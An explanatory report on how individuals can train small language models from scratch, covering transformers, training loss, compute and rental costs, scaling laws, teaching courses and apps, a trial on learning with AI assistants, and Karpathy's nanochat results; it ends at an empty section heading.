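# Building a Language Model from Scratch with Coding Assistants: What Individuals Can Do and What It Shows About Access to Capability

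## How a language model is built and what that takes

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of text in a sequence. By repeating the prediction and adding each new piece to the text, it can write essays, answer questions and produce working code. The program contains numbers called parameters, from a few thousand in a toy model to hundreds of billions in the products of large companies. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. A handful of companies with very large data centers train the most capable models, but one person can now train a small one for the price of a meal or for a few hundred dollars, often with the help of a coding assistant, an AI system that helps people write and repair code. How much capability one person can achieve this way depends on what the work involves and which parts of it are scarce.

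People who build their own language model usually say that they trained it "from scratch". In the guide *What are the main stages of building a large language model (LLM)*, the phrase means starting from random parameters and creating the data and the training pipeline that turn them into a language model. The underlying software can still be someone else's, and almost everyone uses PyTorch or a similar free library to handle the calculus and run the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does the arithmetic. A rare exception is *microgpt* (2026) by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, which is 200 lines of plain Python and needs no library. The script trains a model with 4,192 parameters on 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "karia" and "lenne". Karpathy regards everything beyond those 200 lines as efficiency. That is fair, but no model of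 useful size can be trained without that efficiency, which the libraries provide for free.

Professional teams borrow designs just as freely. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training the company's 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, notes that the makers of the Chinese model family Qwen started from the design of Meta's Llama, and that Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek's. These teams reused the design but still began training with random parameters.

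### Text, tokens and the transformer

The builder first needs a large amount of text, usually from the web. Someone has to remove duplicates and junk, check the licenses, and set aside a held-out portion that the model never trains on. Few individuals collect the text themselves, since large cleaned collections such as FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, are free to download. Choosing among these collections is hard, and Hugging Face ranks data curation above every other influence on the result. Its engineers report, for instance, that scientific preprints can, counterintuitively, make a small model worse, because their narrow academic style is so far from the varied text that models learn best from. For its own trial runs on a 1-billion-parameter model, the company used 70% educational web pages, 20% material for learning Python and 10% mathematics.

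A separate small program, the tokenizer, then splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each a number. The most popular method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighboring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. About 50,000 tokens are usually enough for English, while multilingual models often need more than 100,000; GPT-2's English tokenizer splits one sample Arabic sentence into over a hundred tokens. A larger vocabulary adds parameters to the model because every token needs its own row of them. With 768 numbers per row, a common width for small models, 50,000 tokens take up 38 million parameters, more than a third of a 100-million-parameter model.

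The model is nearly always a transformer, a design from 2017. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, incorporates the token's position, and passes these lists through a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, scores how well the current position matches every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in information from the earlier positions in those proportions. Information moves between tokens only in this part. The second part is a small network that processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to its input, which keeps deep stacks trainable. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

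### One sentence, one training step

A tokenizer might split the sentence "The kettle is hot." into five tokens (the four words and the full stop) and put a start marker in front. The model then predicts all five tokens in one pass, each from only the tokens before it. A mask in the attention step hides the later tokens, so no prediction can use the token it is meant to predict.

Next comes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For each position the program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes the negative logarithm of it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0; as the probability shrinks toward zero, the loss grows without limit. Here is how a half-trained model might do, with invented probabilities:

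| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| The kettle | is | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| The kettle is | hot | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| The kettle is hot | . | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The average, about 3.1, is the loss for the sentence. A model with random parameters spreads its probability almost evenly over 50,000 tokens, so its loss would be much worse, at about ln(50,000), or 10.8. Builders compare the first loss they measure with this value, because a large difference points to a bug.

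The program now works backward from the loss through every calculation that led to it, and finds for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. This rate of change is called the gradient. In Karpathy's miniature example, the loss is a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient for a is 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.004. An optimizer, usually Adam, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This update completes the step and makes "kettle" very slightly more probable after "The".

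Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, repeats this training step many times, with many texts at a time. One configuration of Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter test model trains for 20,000 steps of about 1.5 million tokens each. Karpathy's script uses one name per step, and over 1,000 steps its loss falls from 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 tokens, to 2.37. The loop contains no rules of grammar or facts, so anything the parameters encode about either is there because it lowers the loss.

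### Post-training and evaluation

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The builder first fine-tunes the model by running the same training loop as in pretraining on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case instructions with good answers. The builder may then train it on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring program rewards the better ones.

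Loss on held-out text is the easiest measure of a model's quality, but it can mislead. Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it shows a lower loss without being more capable, and losses from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. Builders therefore also use standard question sets: MMLU for academic knowledge in 57 subjects, GSM8K for school mathematics, and HumanEval for writing short Python functions. Early in training, a model does badly at picking a letter from A to D even when it has some grasp of the subject, so in its small trials Hugging Face compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Its engineers also advise running the test suite on other people's models first, to check that it reproduces their published scores. Scores are inflated if test questions have leaked into the training text.

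### What the arithmetic costs

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the quantity on which the price depends (and in which some legal thresholds are set). A simple formula estimates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which first showed how predictably loss falls as models grow, used this estimate. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of 6. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs two calculations of the same size, one for the gradients of the parameters and one for the gradients that the layer below requires, which makes four more. The formula leaves out the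 work of comparing positions in attention. For a small model of width 768 reading 1,024 tokens at a time, the chapter's correction for this adds about a sixth to the estimate.

With a fixed amount of compute, a builder can train a larger model or use more text, and for a while the field made models too large and trained them on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a builder with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. In line with this, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to check this conclusion and found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the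 schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so results measured partway through a run were worse than those from a run planned for that length. Hoffmann's team then tested their own rule by training Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as the older Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

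Chinchilla's ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, and this has become the rule of thumb. The number comes from measurement, though it is possible to see where it sits in the mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens to the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text. If the exponents α and β are about equal, the cheapest way to a given loss makes the two penalties equal, and D/N then comes out as (B/A) to the power 1/α, whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a ratio of 20 corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A when α is about 0.35.

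A different collection of text would give different constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which models trained on better data needed fewer tokens per parameter. The rule also leaves out the cost of using the model afterward, which is lower for a small model. Companies that expect heavy use therefore train small models on far more tokens per parameter than the rule gives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 1,900 for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the ratio is higher still for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. An amateur with $50 has no such reason to exceed the ratio. This matters when comparing an amateur's 100-million-parameter model with a company's model of the same size, because the company may have spent a hundred times as much on it.

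For example, a model with 100 million parameters needs 2 billion tokens, so training it takes 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸, operations. EleutherAI's *transformer math* explains that dividing this number by the speed the hardware actually reaches gives the training time. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU that anyone can rent by the hour, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. *LLM training*, a set of engineering notes, assumes that training reaches 40% of that peak, at which rate the run takes 51 minutes on one H100. Hugging Face measured a slightly lower speed. Its test model, with 1.24 billion parameters, processed 42,000 tokens a second on each H100, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the example run would take 1.1 hours.

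That much H100 time rents for about three dollars. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put an H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28. An October report by the same outlet, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), found a median advertised rate of $3.53. A beginner's code will probably use the chip less efficiently. At a tenth of peak speed, the run takes 3.4 hours and costs $10.

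Larger models are where the money goes. Since the tokens grow along with the parameters, a model ten times the size needs a hundred times the compute. The table takes the token counts and operations of Hoffmann and colleagues for all but the smallest model, and applies Hugging Face's measured speed and the November price:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
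| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | $3 |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 17 | $50 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 108 | $320 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11,000 | $33,000 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 516,000 | $1.5 million |

The estimates in the lower rows are optimistic. Training the largest model takes more memory than any single GPU has, and 516,000 hours is 59 years, so the builder has to spread the work over hundreds or thousands of linked chips, which cost more and fail more often. All the estimates assume that the run works the first time.

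### What the builder has to bring

Building a language model takes code, data, compute, knowledge of how the process works, and judgement about what to try and which results to trust. Coding assistants help with some of these much more than others.

Knowledge is the easiest requirement to meet. Public textbooks, papers and lecture videos describe the stages above, and a current assistant will explain any of them at whatever level the builder needs. Coding assistants are designed to help with the code. The algorithm is short enough that Karpathy wrote it in 200 lines, and free projects such as nanochat already cover every stage of building a small chatbot. Training on hundreds of GPUs requires far more complex software. Megatron-LM, one of the standard frameworks, has a core of 93,000 lines, and Hugging Face rates it hard for beginners. An assistant that can read such a codebase makes it easier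 to use. A coding agent helps more, because it also runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again by itself.

Getting the data mostly means downloading it. An assistant can write the scripts that fetch and filter it, and can generate example conversations for fine-tuning. It can't supply private text, knowledge that nobody has written down, or compute. It may stretch a compute budget by finding waste in the code, perhaps several times over if the first version was poor, but the builder still has to pay for the computing time.

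The remaining requirement is judgement, and it is much less clear what an assistant contributes to it. Hugging Face's accounts give some idea of what it costs. The main run of SmolLM3 took 276,480 GPU-hours, and trial runs, debugging and a restart took another 161,280. At the November rental price, that second figure comes to about $476,000, which an experienced team spent on finding out what worked. The team had to restart after a trillion tokens, and it found one bug in how its software divided the work among GPUs only after the small trials were over. Many such errors give no obvious sign. If a faulty mask lets the model use the next token while predicting it, for example, the program runs without an error message and the loss curve looks excellent, so a builder who trusts the curve won't notice that the model is worthless. A good assistant may catch this, but it may also have written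 the faulty mask, in which case a person or some other check is needed to find the mistake.

Hugging Face's engineers think that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3 if they had enough compute. Their estimate applies to people who have done it before, so it implies that compute and judgement are scarcer than labor. An assistant that supplied judgement as well as code would leave compute as the main limit on what one person could build.

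### Other ways to have a model, and the worry about spread

Training is only one way to get a capable model. Many companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt by fine-tuning. People can also pay for access, through an app or a programming interface, to a model that stays on a company's computers. Hugging Face opens its own training manual with "Maybe you don't need to train your own model" and tells readers to spend a few days with an existing one first. The company argues that even fine-tuning a model on another trillion tokens can cost less than training one from random parameters on ten trillion.

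The three routes also differ in who can intervene. A company that rents out a model can watch for abuse and close an account. Once a user has downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back or see what the user does with it. If the user trained the model, there is no outside maker to intervene.

Proliferation here means the spread of a dangerous capability to more people than anyone can watch or deter. The fear is that if one person with an AI assistant and a modest budget can build a model that gives real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, rules for a few large companies will not contain the danger. Whether training from scratch adds to that danger depends on how good the person's model is and whether they could have downloaded or rented a better one the same day.

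## Books, courses and apps that teach the building of a language model

Most people who build their first language model follow a book, a course or an app, and they build the model to learn from it rather than to use it. Sebastian Raschka's book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* (2024) takes programmers through all the code in 368 pages. Stanford puts the lectures and assignments for its course CS336 online for anyone to follow. The charity freeCodeCamp has a free video course on training a 25-million-parameter model on an ordinary processor. Language Model Builder, which Felix Rieseberg released in July 2026, is a free Mac app that requires no programming. The app's row in this table describes a run by Flavio Copes, a software engineer who wrote up his results in *Build a language model on your Mac with Language Model Builder*.

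| | Assumed knowledge | Model | Training text | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka's book | Good Python | 124 million parameters | One short story | Laptop, 5 minutes |
| CS336 | Python, PyTorch, GPU basics, college mathematics, machine learning | Several small ones | Children's stories and web pages (2024 edition) | Rented GPU, ten weeks of coursework |
| freeCodeCamp | Some Python | 25 million parameters | Mostly Python code | Ordinary processor, short runs |
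| Language Model Builder | None | 19.3 million parameters | Children's stories | M4 Pro Mac, under an hour |

### One short story, then OpenAI's parameters

Raschka's readers write the attention layers, the full model and the training loop themselves, using PyTorch but no ready-made language-model library. The book's code repository, *LLMs from scratch*, includes an introduction for people new to PyTorch. By the fifth chapter, readers have a model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They pretrain it on "The Verdict", a short story by Edith Wharton that is about 5,000 tokens long. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size should be trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, half a million times as many.

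The model memorizes the story. When a class at San Diego State University ran the book's script, the training loss after ten passes was 0.358, while the loss on the held-out part of the story was 6.542 (SDSU, 2025). These losses correspond to a probability of about 70% for the correct next token in the training text and about 0.14% in the held-out text. Asked to continue "Every effort moves you", the model reproduced Wharton's words, "She wanted him vindicated--and by me!" *Pretraining on Unlabeled Data*, the chapter summary from the book's publisher, Manning, treats this memorization as expected with so little text.

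Readers then download the parameters that OpenAI released for GPT-2 and load them into their own program. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 22* (Thomas, 2025), from a programmer's series of posts about working through the book, shows the output before and after this step. Thomas's own model, which took 11 seconds to train on a gaming GPU, produced strings like "was down surprise a was one of lo". With OpenAI's parameters, the program continued the same prompt with "as far as the hand can go until the end of your turn", which Thomas thought could pass for part of a game's instructions.

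Apart from a few settings, such as the length of text the model can process at once, the program was the same both times. The difference in ability therefore came entirely from the parameters, and so from the text and computing time OpenAI used to train them. Thomas later pretrained a model of this size on web pages, using the same GPU. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (2025) reports that it came close to the original GPT-2 after just over 48 hours, nearly 16,000 times as long as the run on Wharton's story.

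Manning's summary gives the cost of pretraining as the reason for using OpenAI's GPT-2 parameters. In later chapters, readers fine-tune GPT-2 to make a text classifier and an assistant that follows instructions. They write the code from scratch, but the model learned English during OpenAI's pretraining. This is a sensible way to teach, though by the usual definition readers who finish the book have not trained a chatbot from scratch.

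### Stanford's version

CS336 is far more demanding. Students write at least ten times as much code as in other classes and are not allowed to look at existing implementations. In the first of five assignments, they write the tokenizer, transformer and optimizer, and train a minimal model. In the second, they make the code faster, partly by writing their own version of FlashAttention, a method of computing attention that uses less memory, and by spreading the training over several GPUs. In the third, they fit a scaling law to small training runs to predict the results of a larger one. In the fourth, they turn raw web dumps into training data, and in the fifth, they use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about math problems.

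The first assignment in Stanford's CS336 doesn't need much data. The 2024 edition used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and a sample of OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. For people following at home, the course page lists March 2026 rental prices of $4.99 to $7.49 an hour for a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip than the H100. It also recommends finding bugs on an ordinary processor before paying for a GPU.

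This course gives students practice in the parts of the work that depend on judgement, such as using a small training run to predict the results of a larger one and deciding which web pages to keep as training data. Of the four, only this course gives much practice in either. Students do not come away with an impressive chatbot.

### Small models on ordinary computers

freeCodeCamp described its course in two articles that link to the same video, *Build and Train a 25M Parameter LLM From Scratch on Your CPU* (2026) in October and *Build and Train a GLM-5.3-Flash Model From Scratch with Python* (2026) in November, both by Beau Carnes. The second title sounds more ambitious than the project is. GLM-5.3-Flash is a Chinese company's large model, and learners build a miniature with some of the same design features. One is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the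 model's many small networks.

To save parameters, the miniature has a vocabulary of 260 tokens, enough for the 256 possible bytes and a few special markers. Ordinary text therefore takes about one token per character, and the model can process only 192 tokens at once, which is a few short lines of code. It starts by producing random characters and gradually learns Python syntax. Learners then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passes automatic tests. Carnes reports that this raised the number of Python tasks the model solved from 0 to 16 out of 24. The result demonstrates the method well, but it is weak evidence of programming ability because Carnes doesn't say how hard the tasks were or whether the model had been trained on the same ones.

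Language Model Builder hides the code altogether. The user takes a 90-minute interactive introduction, chooses a model size and a dataset, and presses a button. Copes trained his model for 5,330 steps, or 87 million tokens, which at the speed he measured is about 47 minutes of computing. Two thirds of its 19.3 million parameters were in the vocabulary table, because he had chosen GPT-2's tokenizer with its 50,000 tokens. The app saved samples along the way:

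| Step | Loss on held-out text | From the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.95 | "LilyAnth weay clean 167 tomorrow come manHello" |
| 500 | 2.85 | "I can know, Ben, I will help you." |
| 2,000 | 2.22 | "He was so excited to eat the cheese." |
| 5,000 | 1.96 | "The ball loved to bounce all day long." |

Copes then fine-tuned the model on 2,260 everyday conversations, which took under nine minutes. It learned to take the assistant's turn and to stop when it had finished, but its replies weren't useful. When asked what to eat for breakfast, it suggested "a fast-up or a wide-time track". It also stopped writing stories, since the conversations contained none.

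He also trained a much smaller model, with 2.1 million parameters, on a file of Shakespeare. Training took seven minutes and made 146 passes over the text. The loss on held-out text was lowest at step 600 and rose for the remaining 4,400 steps, while the training loss kept falling. Raschka's readers see the same problem when they train a model on Wharton's writing, but this app saves a copy of the model from when the held-out loss was lowest.

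### Why a small model can tell a story

Until 2023 it wasn't obvious that a model as small as Copes's could write a sensible paragraph. Models of around 125 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) suspected that the breadth of the text caused this. A model trained on the web or an encyclopedia has to use its parameters for countless names, facts and subjects as well as for grammar. They wanted a collection of text that kept the grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning but removed most of the rest.

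Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a child of three or four would understand. The models kept producing much the same story, so Eldan and Li required each story to use a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words. Some stories also had to contain a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending.

Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories of several paragraphs from this collection. Eldan and Li also had a model of 28 million parameters and GPT-2 XL, which is more than fifty times as large, continue a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In GPT-2 XL's continuation, Tom says that soup must be "fresh like your daughter". In the small model's, the soup is bitter, and Tom apologizes and finds Jane some bread and cheese.

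The comparison used a prompt in the style of the small model's training stories, and GPT-2 XL can write about thousands of subjects that those stories don't cover. The smallest models can fail to follow the details of even a children's story. In one test, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog, but her mother says no. A model with 33 million parameters continued the story with Lily asking her father for a cat, while one with 2.5 million had her ask her mother for a dog again. The smaller model also had a girl called Alice introduce herself as Daisy.

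Models trained on stories can do almost nothing else. When asked what a circle is, Copes's fine-tuned model answered, "A square is a circle with six buildon". freeCodeCamp's slightly larger model was trained on Python and can write a little of it, but can't be expected to write stories. Models of this size can't store a broad range of facts, follow a long argument or write a long program, even after fine-tuning.

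TinyStories also involves borrowing, though less visibly than Raschka's book. Its small models start from random parameters, so they are built from scratch in the usual sense, but much larger models generated all their training text. A small model can do well at a narrow task if people or a larger model can produce enough suitable text for it. This matters less to the worry about dangerous capability than it may seem, because the method relied on stories that require only a toddler's knowledge of the world, and it is hard to think of a dangerous skill that requires so little.

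### Does building with an assistant teach anything?

A beginner could also skip all four kinds of teaching and ask a coding agent for a small language model. The best evidence so far on whether people learn anything that way is a randomized trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The trial concerned a programming library, not language models, but the situation is similar because people who can program have to get something unfamiliar working.

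Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week and had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and retrieving records and handling the missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

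The group with the assistant did worse on the quiz, averaging 50% against the other group's 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%, though the paper reports 17%.) If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, but everyone in it completed both tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

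The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant had more practice, since they ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had help. This is plausible, though Shen and Tamkin did not include the breakdown by question type in their preregistered plan.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

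| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

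The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as people with no assistant. The table is a weak basis for study advice, because the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked only about concepts may have been keener or better programmers, and Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns.

The trial has other limits. It lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't test what they remembered later. They received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study a library they might never use again. The assistant was a chat window with a model that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because the user has even less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study, fits that expectation. Its participants built websites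 with coding agents or mostly by themselves, then answered questions about their code and extended it. The study concluded that agents raise productivity and harm understanding.

A ban on AI was hard to enforce even in an experiment. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

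### What CS336 allows

The 2026 rules for CS336, Stanford's ten-week course, let students ask a language model about low-level programming details or high-level concepts, but not use one to solve the assignment. The staff also urge students to turn off AI autocomplete, which they have found "makes it much harder to engage deeply with the content". The 2025 rules also allowed students to ask a model questions but not to have it solve the assignment.

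Stanford's CS336 includes written instructions for coding agents in a file in the assignment folder, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads automatically (AI Beat, 2026). *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026) tells the agent to act as a teaching assistant and help through explanation and feedback. According to AIToolly's *Stanford University Establishes Strict AI Agent Guidelines for CS336* (2026), the agent may not write code, fill in the parts left for the student, or supply direct fixes. Students can delete the file, but it works for people who want to learn and might otherwise slip into letting the agent do the work, as four people in the trial did between the first task and the second.

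The permitted uses are close to those in the table's "asked only about concepts" row. The staff base their rule on teaching experience, and the trial supports it modestly at best.

### A working model and an understanding of it

Writing all the code by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. Raschka recommends retyping the book's code and using the exercises as a check, and Thomas found that typing it helped him remember how the parts fit together. Yet after training his first model, Thomas wrote that he didn't understand in any detail how optimizers work. PyTorch supplies the optimizer, so he could train the model without that knowledge.

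People who don't write the code themselves can still learn. In *How to build an LLM from scratch*, Copes tells software engineers that they won't have to derive equations and promises them a better sense of where a language model can go wrong. His notes show that he recognized his first loss, 10.86, as the value for an even guess over the whole vocabulary, and that he could tell from two curves that the Shakespeare model had begun to overfit. He learned to interpret a training run without writing its code, but that alone did not equip him to repair a broken one.

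This may not matter to someone who only wants the model, as long as everything works, but it does matter when the program runs and gives wrong results. Most errors in the Trio tasks produced an error message, whereas a faulty attention mask produces none. A builder who handed over the coding needs at least some habit of checking the model's output, such as generating a few sentences and reading them.

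## nanochat: a chatbot trained for about $100

Someone who wants a chatbot more than to learn how to build one can run existing code. In October 2025 Karpathy published *nanochat*, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step from raw web pages to a chat window in the browser. Karpathy (2025) tells readers to rent a machine with eight H100s for about $24 an hour, start a single script and wait about four hours. His example run took three hours and 51 minutes, which comes to $92 at that price. Together AI, which rents out GPUs, puts the cost of the same run at about $130 on its own machines.

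Karpathy wrote nanochat for a course he was preparing, and he wanted people to read the code. The script works just as well for people who haven't read it, as long as they can rent the machine and type a few commands. The script also runs on a single GPU, but takes eight times as long.

### From web pages to a chat window

A GitHub user called ffcai ran the script two days after the release and published the full log. The times in this table come from ffcai (2025), *nanochat training report*, and the chat dataset sizes come from Willison (2025), *nanochat*.

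| Stage | Training data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 2 billion characters of web pages | 1 minute |
| Pretraining | 11.2 billion tokens of educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 2 hours 51 minutes |
| Midtraining | 568,000 conversations, multiple-choice questions and math problems | 8 minutes |
| Fine-tuning | About 21,000 examples of the same kinds | 6 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning (optional) | School math problems | Not run |

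Tests and other overhead took up the remaining half hour or so.

The tokenizer has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. It uses 7% fewer tokens than GPT-2's tokenizer on a sample news article and 15% fewer on a sample of code, so the model processes more text in the same computing time. However, the tokenizer was trained on English pages, and it splits a Korean sample into almost twice as many tokens as GPT-4's tokenizer.

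The model has 561 million parameters, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for 11.2 billion tokens of pretraining text. According to comments in the script, which *Training Pipeline Architecture* reproduces, that is about 54 billion characters at 4.8 characters per token, or 216 of the files in which Karpathy stores the collection. The script downloads 240 to be safe. If a user trains a larger model and forgets to download more files, the program keeps running but repeats the same text, and the model learns a little more slowly.

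After 21,400 steps, ffcai had a base model that could continue text. It correctly gave Au as the chemical symbol for gold and listed the planets in the right order. But it placed Paris in the south of France and wrote "If yesterday was Friday, then tomorrow will be Monday."

Midtraining uses the same training loop on text in a new format. Most of the text is 460,000 conversations from SmolTalk, a public collection, with special markers to show whose turn it is. Another 100,000 examples are multiple-choice questions, which teach the model to answer with a letter. The last 8,000 are word problems from the training part of GSM8K, which teach simple math and how to use a calculator, according to a comment in *mid_train.py*, the program for this stage. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of 10,000 of the conversations, the same GSM8K problems, and 3,400 school science questions.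 Karpathy dropped midtraining as a separate stage in early 2026.

The optional last stage applies reinforcement learning to the math problems. In October 2025 the standard script skipped this stage, and ffcai did not run it.

### A score of 32% when guessing gives 25%

Karpathy's example run produced these scores. The three multiple-choice tests offer four options for nearly every question.

| Test | Guessing | After midtraining | After fine-tuning |
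|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25% | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | about 0% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | about 0% | 6.7% | 8.5% |

The model scored about 32% on MMLU, the score expected of a student who knew 9% of the answers and guessed the rest. On ARC-Challenge, the equivalent student would know 4%. Guessing doesn't help on GSM8K because the answers are numbers. The model solved 60 of its 1,319 test problems after fine-tuning (a score of 0.0455). Reinforcement learning, the last stage, raised that by two thirds to 100 (0.0758), which left more than 90% of the problems unsolved.

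Midtraining and fine-tuning included practice questions from ARC and GSM8K and thousands of others in the MMLU format, which probably raised these scores somewhat. Such practice is legitimate because the test questions are different. The scores also vary from run to run. With nearly the same code, Karpathy's model wrote 14 of the 164 HumanEval functions correctly and ffcai's wrote six.

For the base model, before any chat training, Karpathy uses a score called CORE, which comes from the DataComp-LM project's work on comparing training data. CORE combines 22 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and language. Since guessing is worth more on some tests than on others, each result first goes through a correction:

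corrected score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

A model that only guesses gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. CORE is the plain average of the 22 corrected scores. Karpathy's $100 model scored 0.2219 and ffcai's scored 0.2103. The largest GPT-2 scored 0.2565, so the first $100 model scored lower than a model from 2019.

The individual scores behind this average vary widely. The ffcai model did best on easy school science, with a corrected score of 0.54, and on completing facts from Wikidata, with 0.53. It scored 0 on a test of following instructions to repeat words, and fell below the guessing baseline on a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The science score means about 65% of answers were right, whereas the same model got only 42% on ARC-Easy after fine-tuning. But the test formats differ, because CORE shows the base model some solved examples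 and doesn't require it to pick a letter, which small models are bad at.

The model is fluent but unreliable in conversation. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, tried a copy that someone else had trained and asked it about dogs. It replied that it was a veterinary doctor who had worked with over 1,000 dogs. Karpathy compares talking to the model with talking to a kindergartener, though the model is worse at arithmetic and less reliable about its own identity than most kindergarteners.

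### How much computing $100 buys

The formula from the first section gives the training compute for pretraining:

6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

nanochat's own count in the ffcai log is 3.9 × 10¹⁹. The two agree so well partly because two errors in the simple formula nearly cancel. The formula counts the 84 million parameters in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, although looking up a row in a table takes no multiplication. It also leaves out the work of comparing positions in attention, which adds slightly more than the table takes away. The eight GPUs ran at 48.5% of their peak speed during training, well above the 10% that a beginner's own code might reach. Anyone who runs the script gets that efficiency without having to understand it.

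Karpathy put a larger nanochat model online for people to try. It has 1.9 billion parameters, a figure that some press reports mistakenly gave for the $100 model. Training the larger model on 38 billion tokens took 33 hours, cost about $800, and used roughly eleven times as much compute as the $100 model. It beats GPT-2, though Karpathy says it falls "dramatically short" of modern models such as GPT-5.

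### From $43,000 to $40

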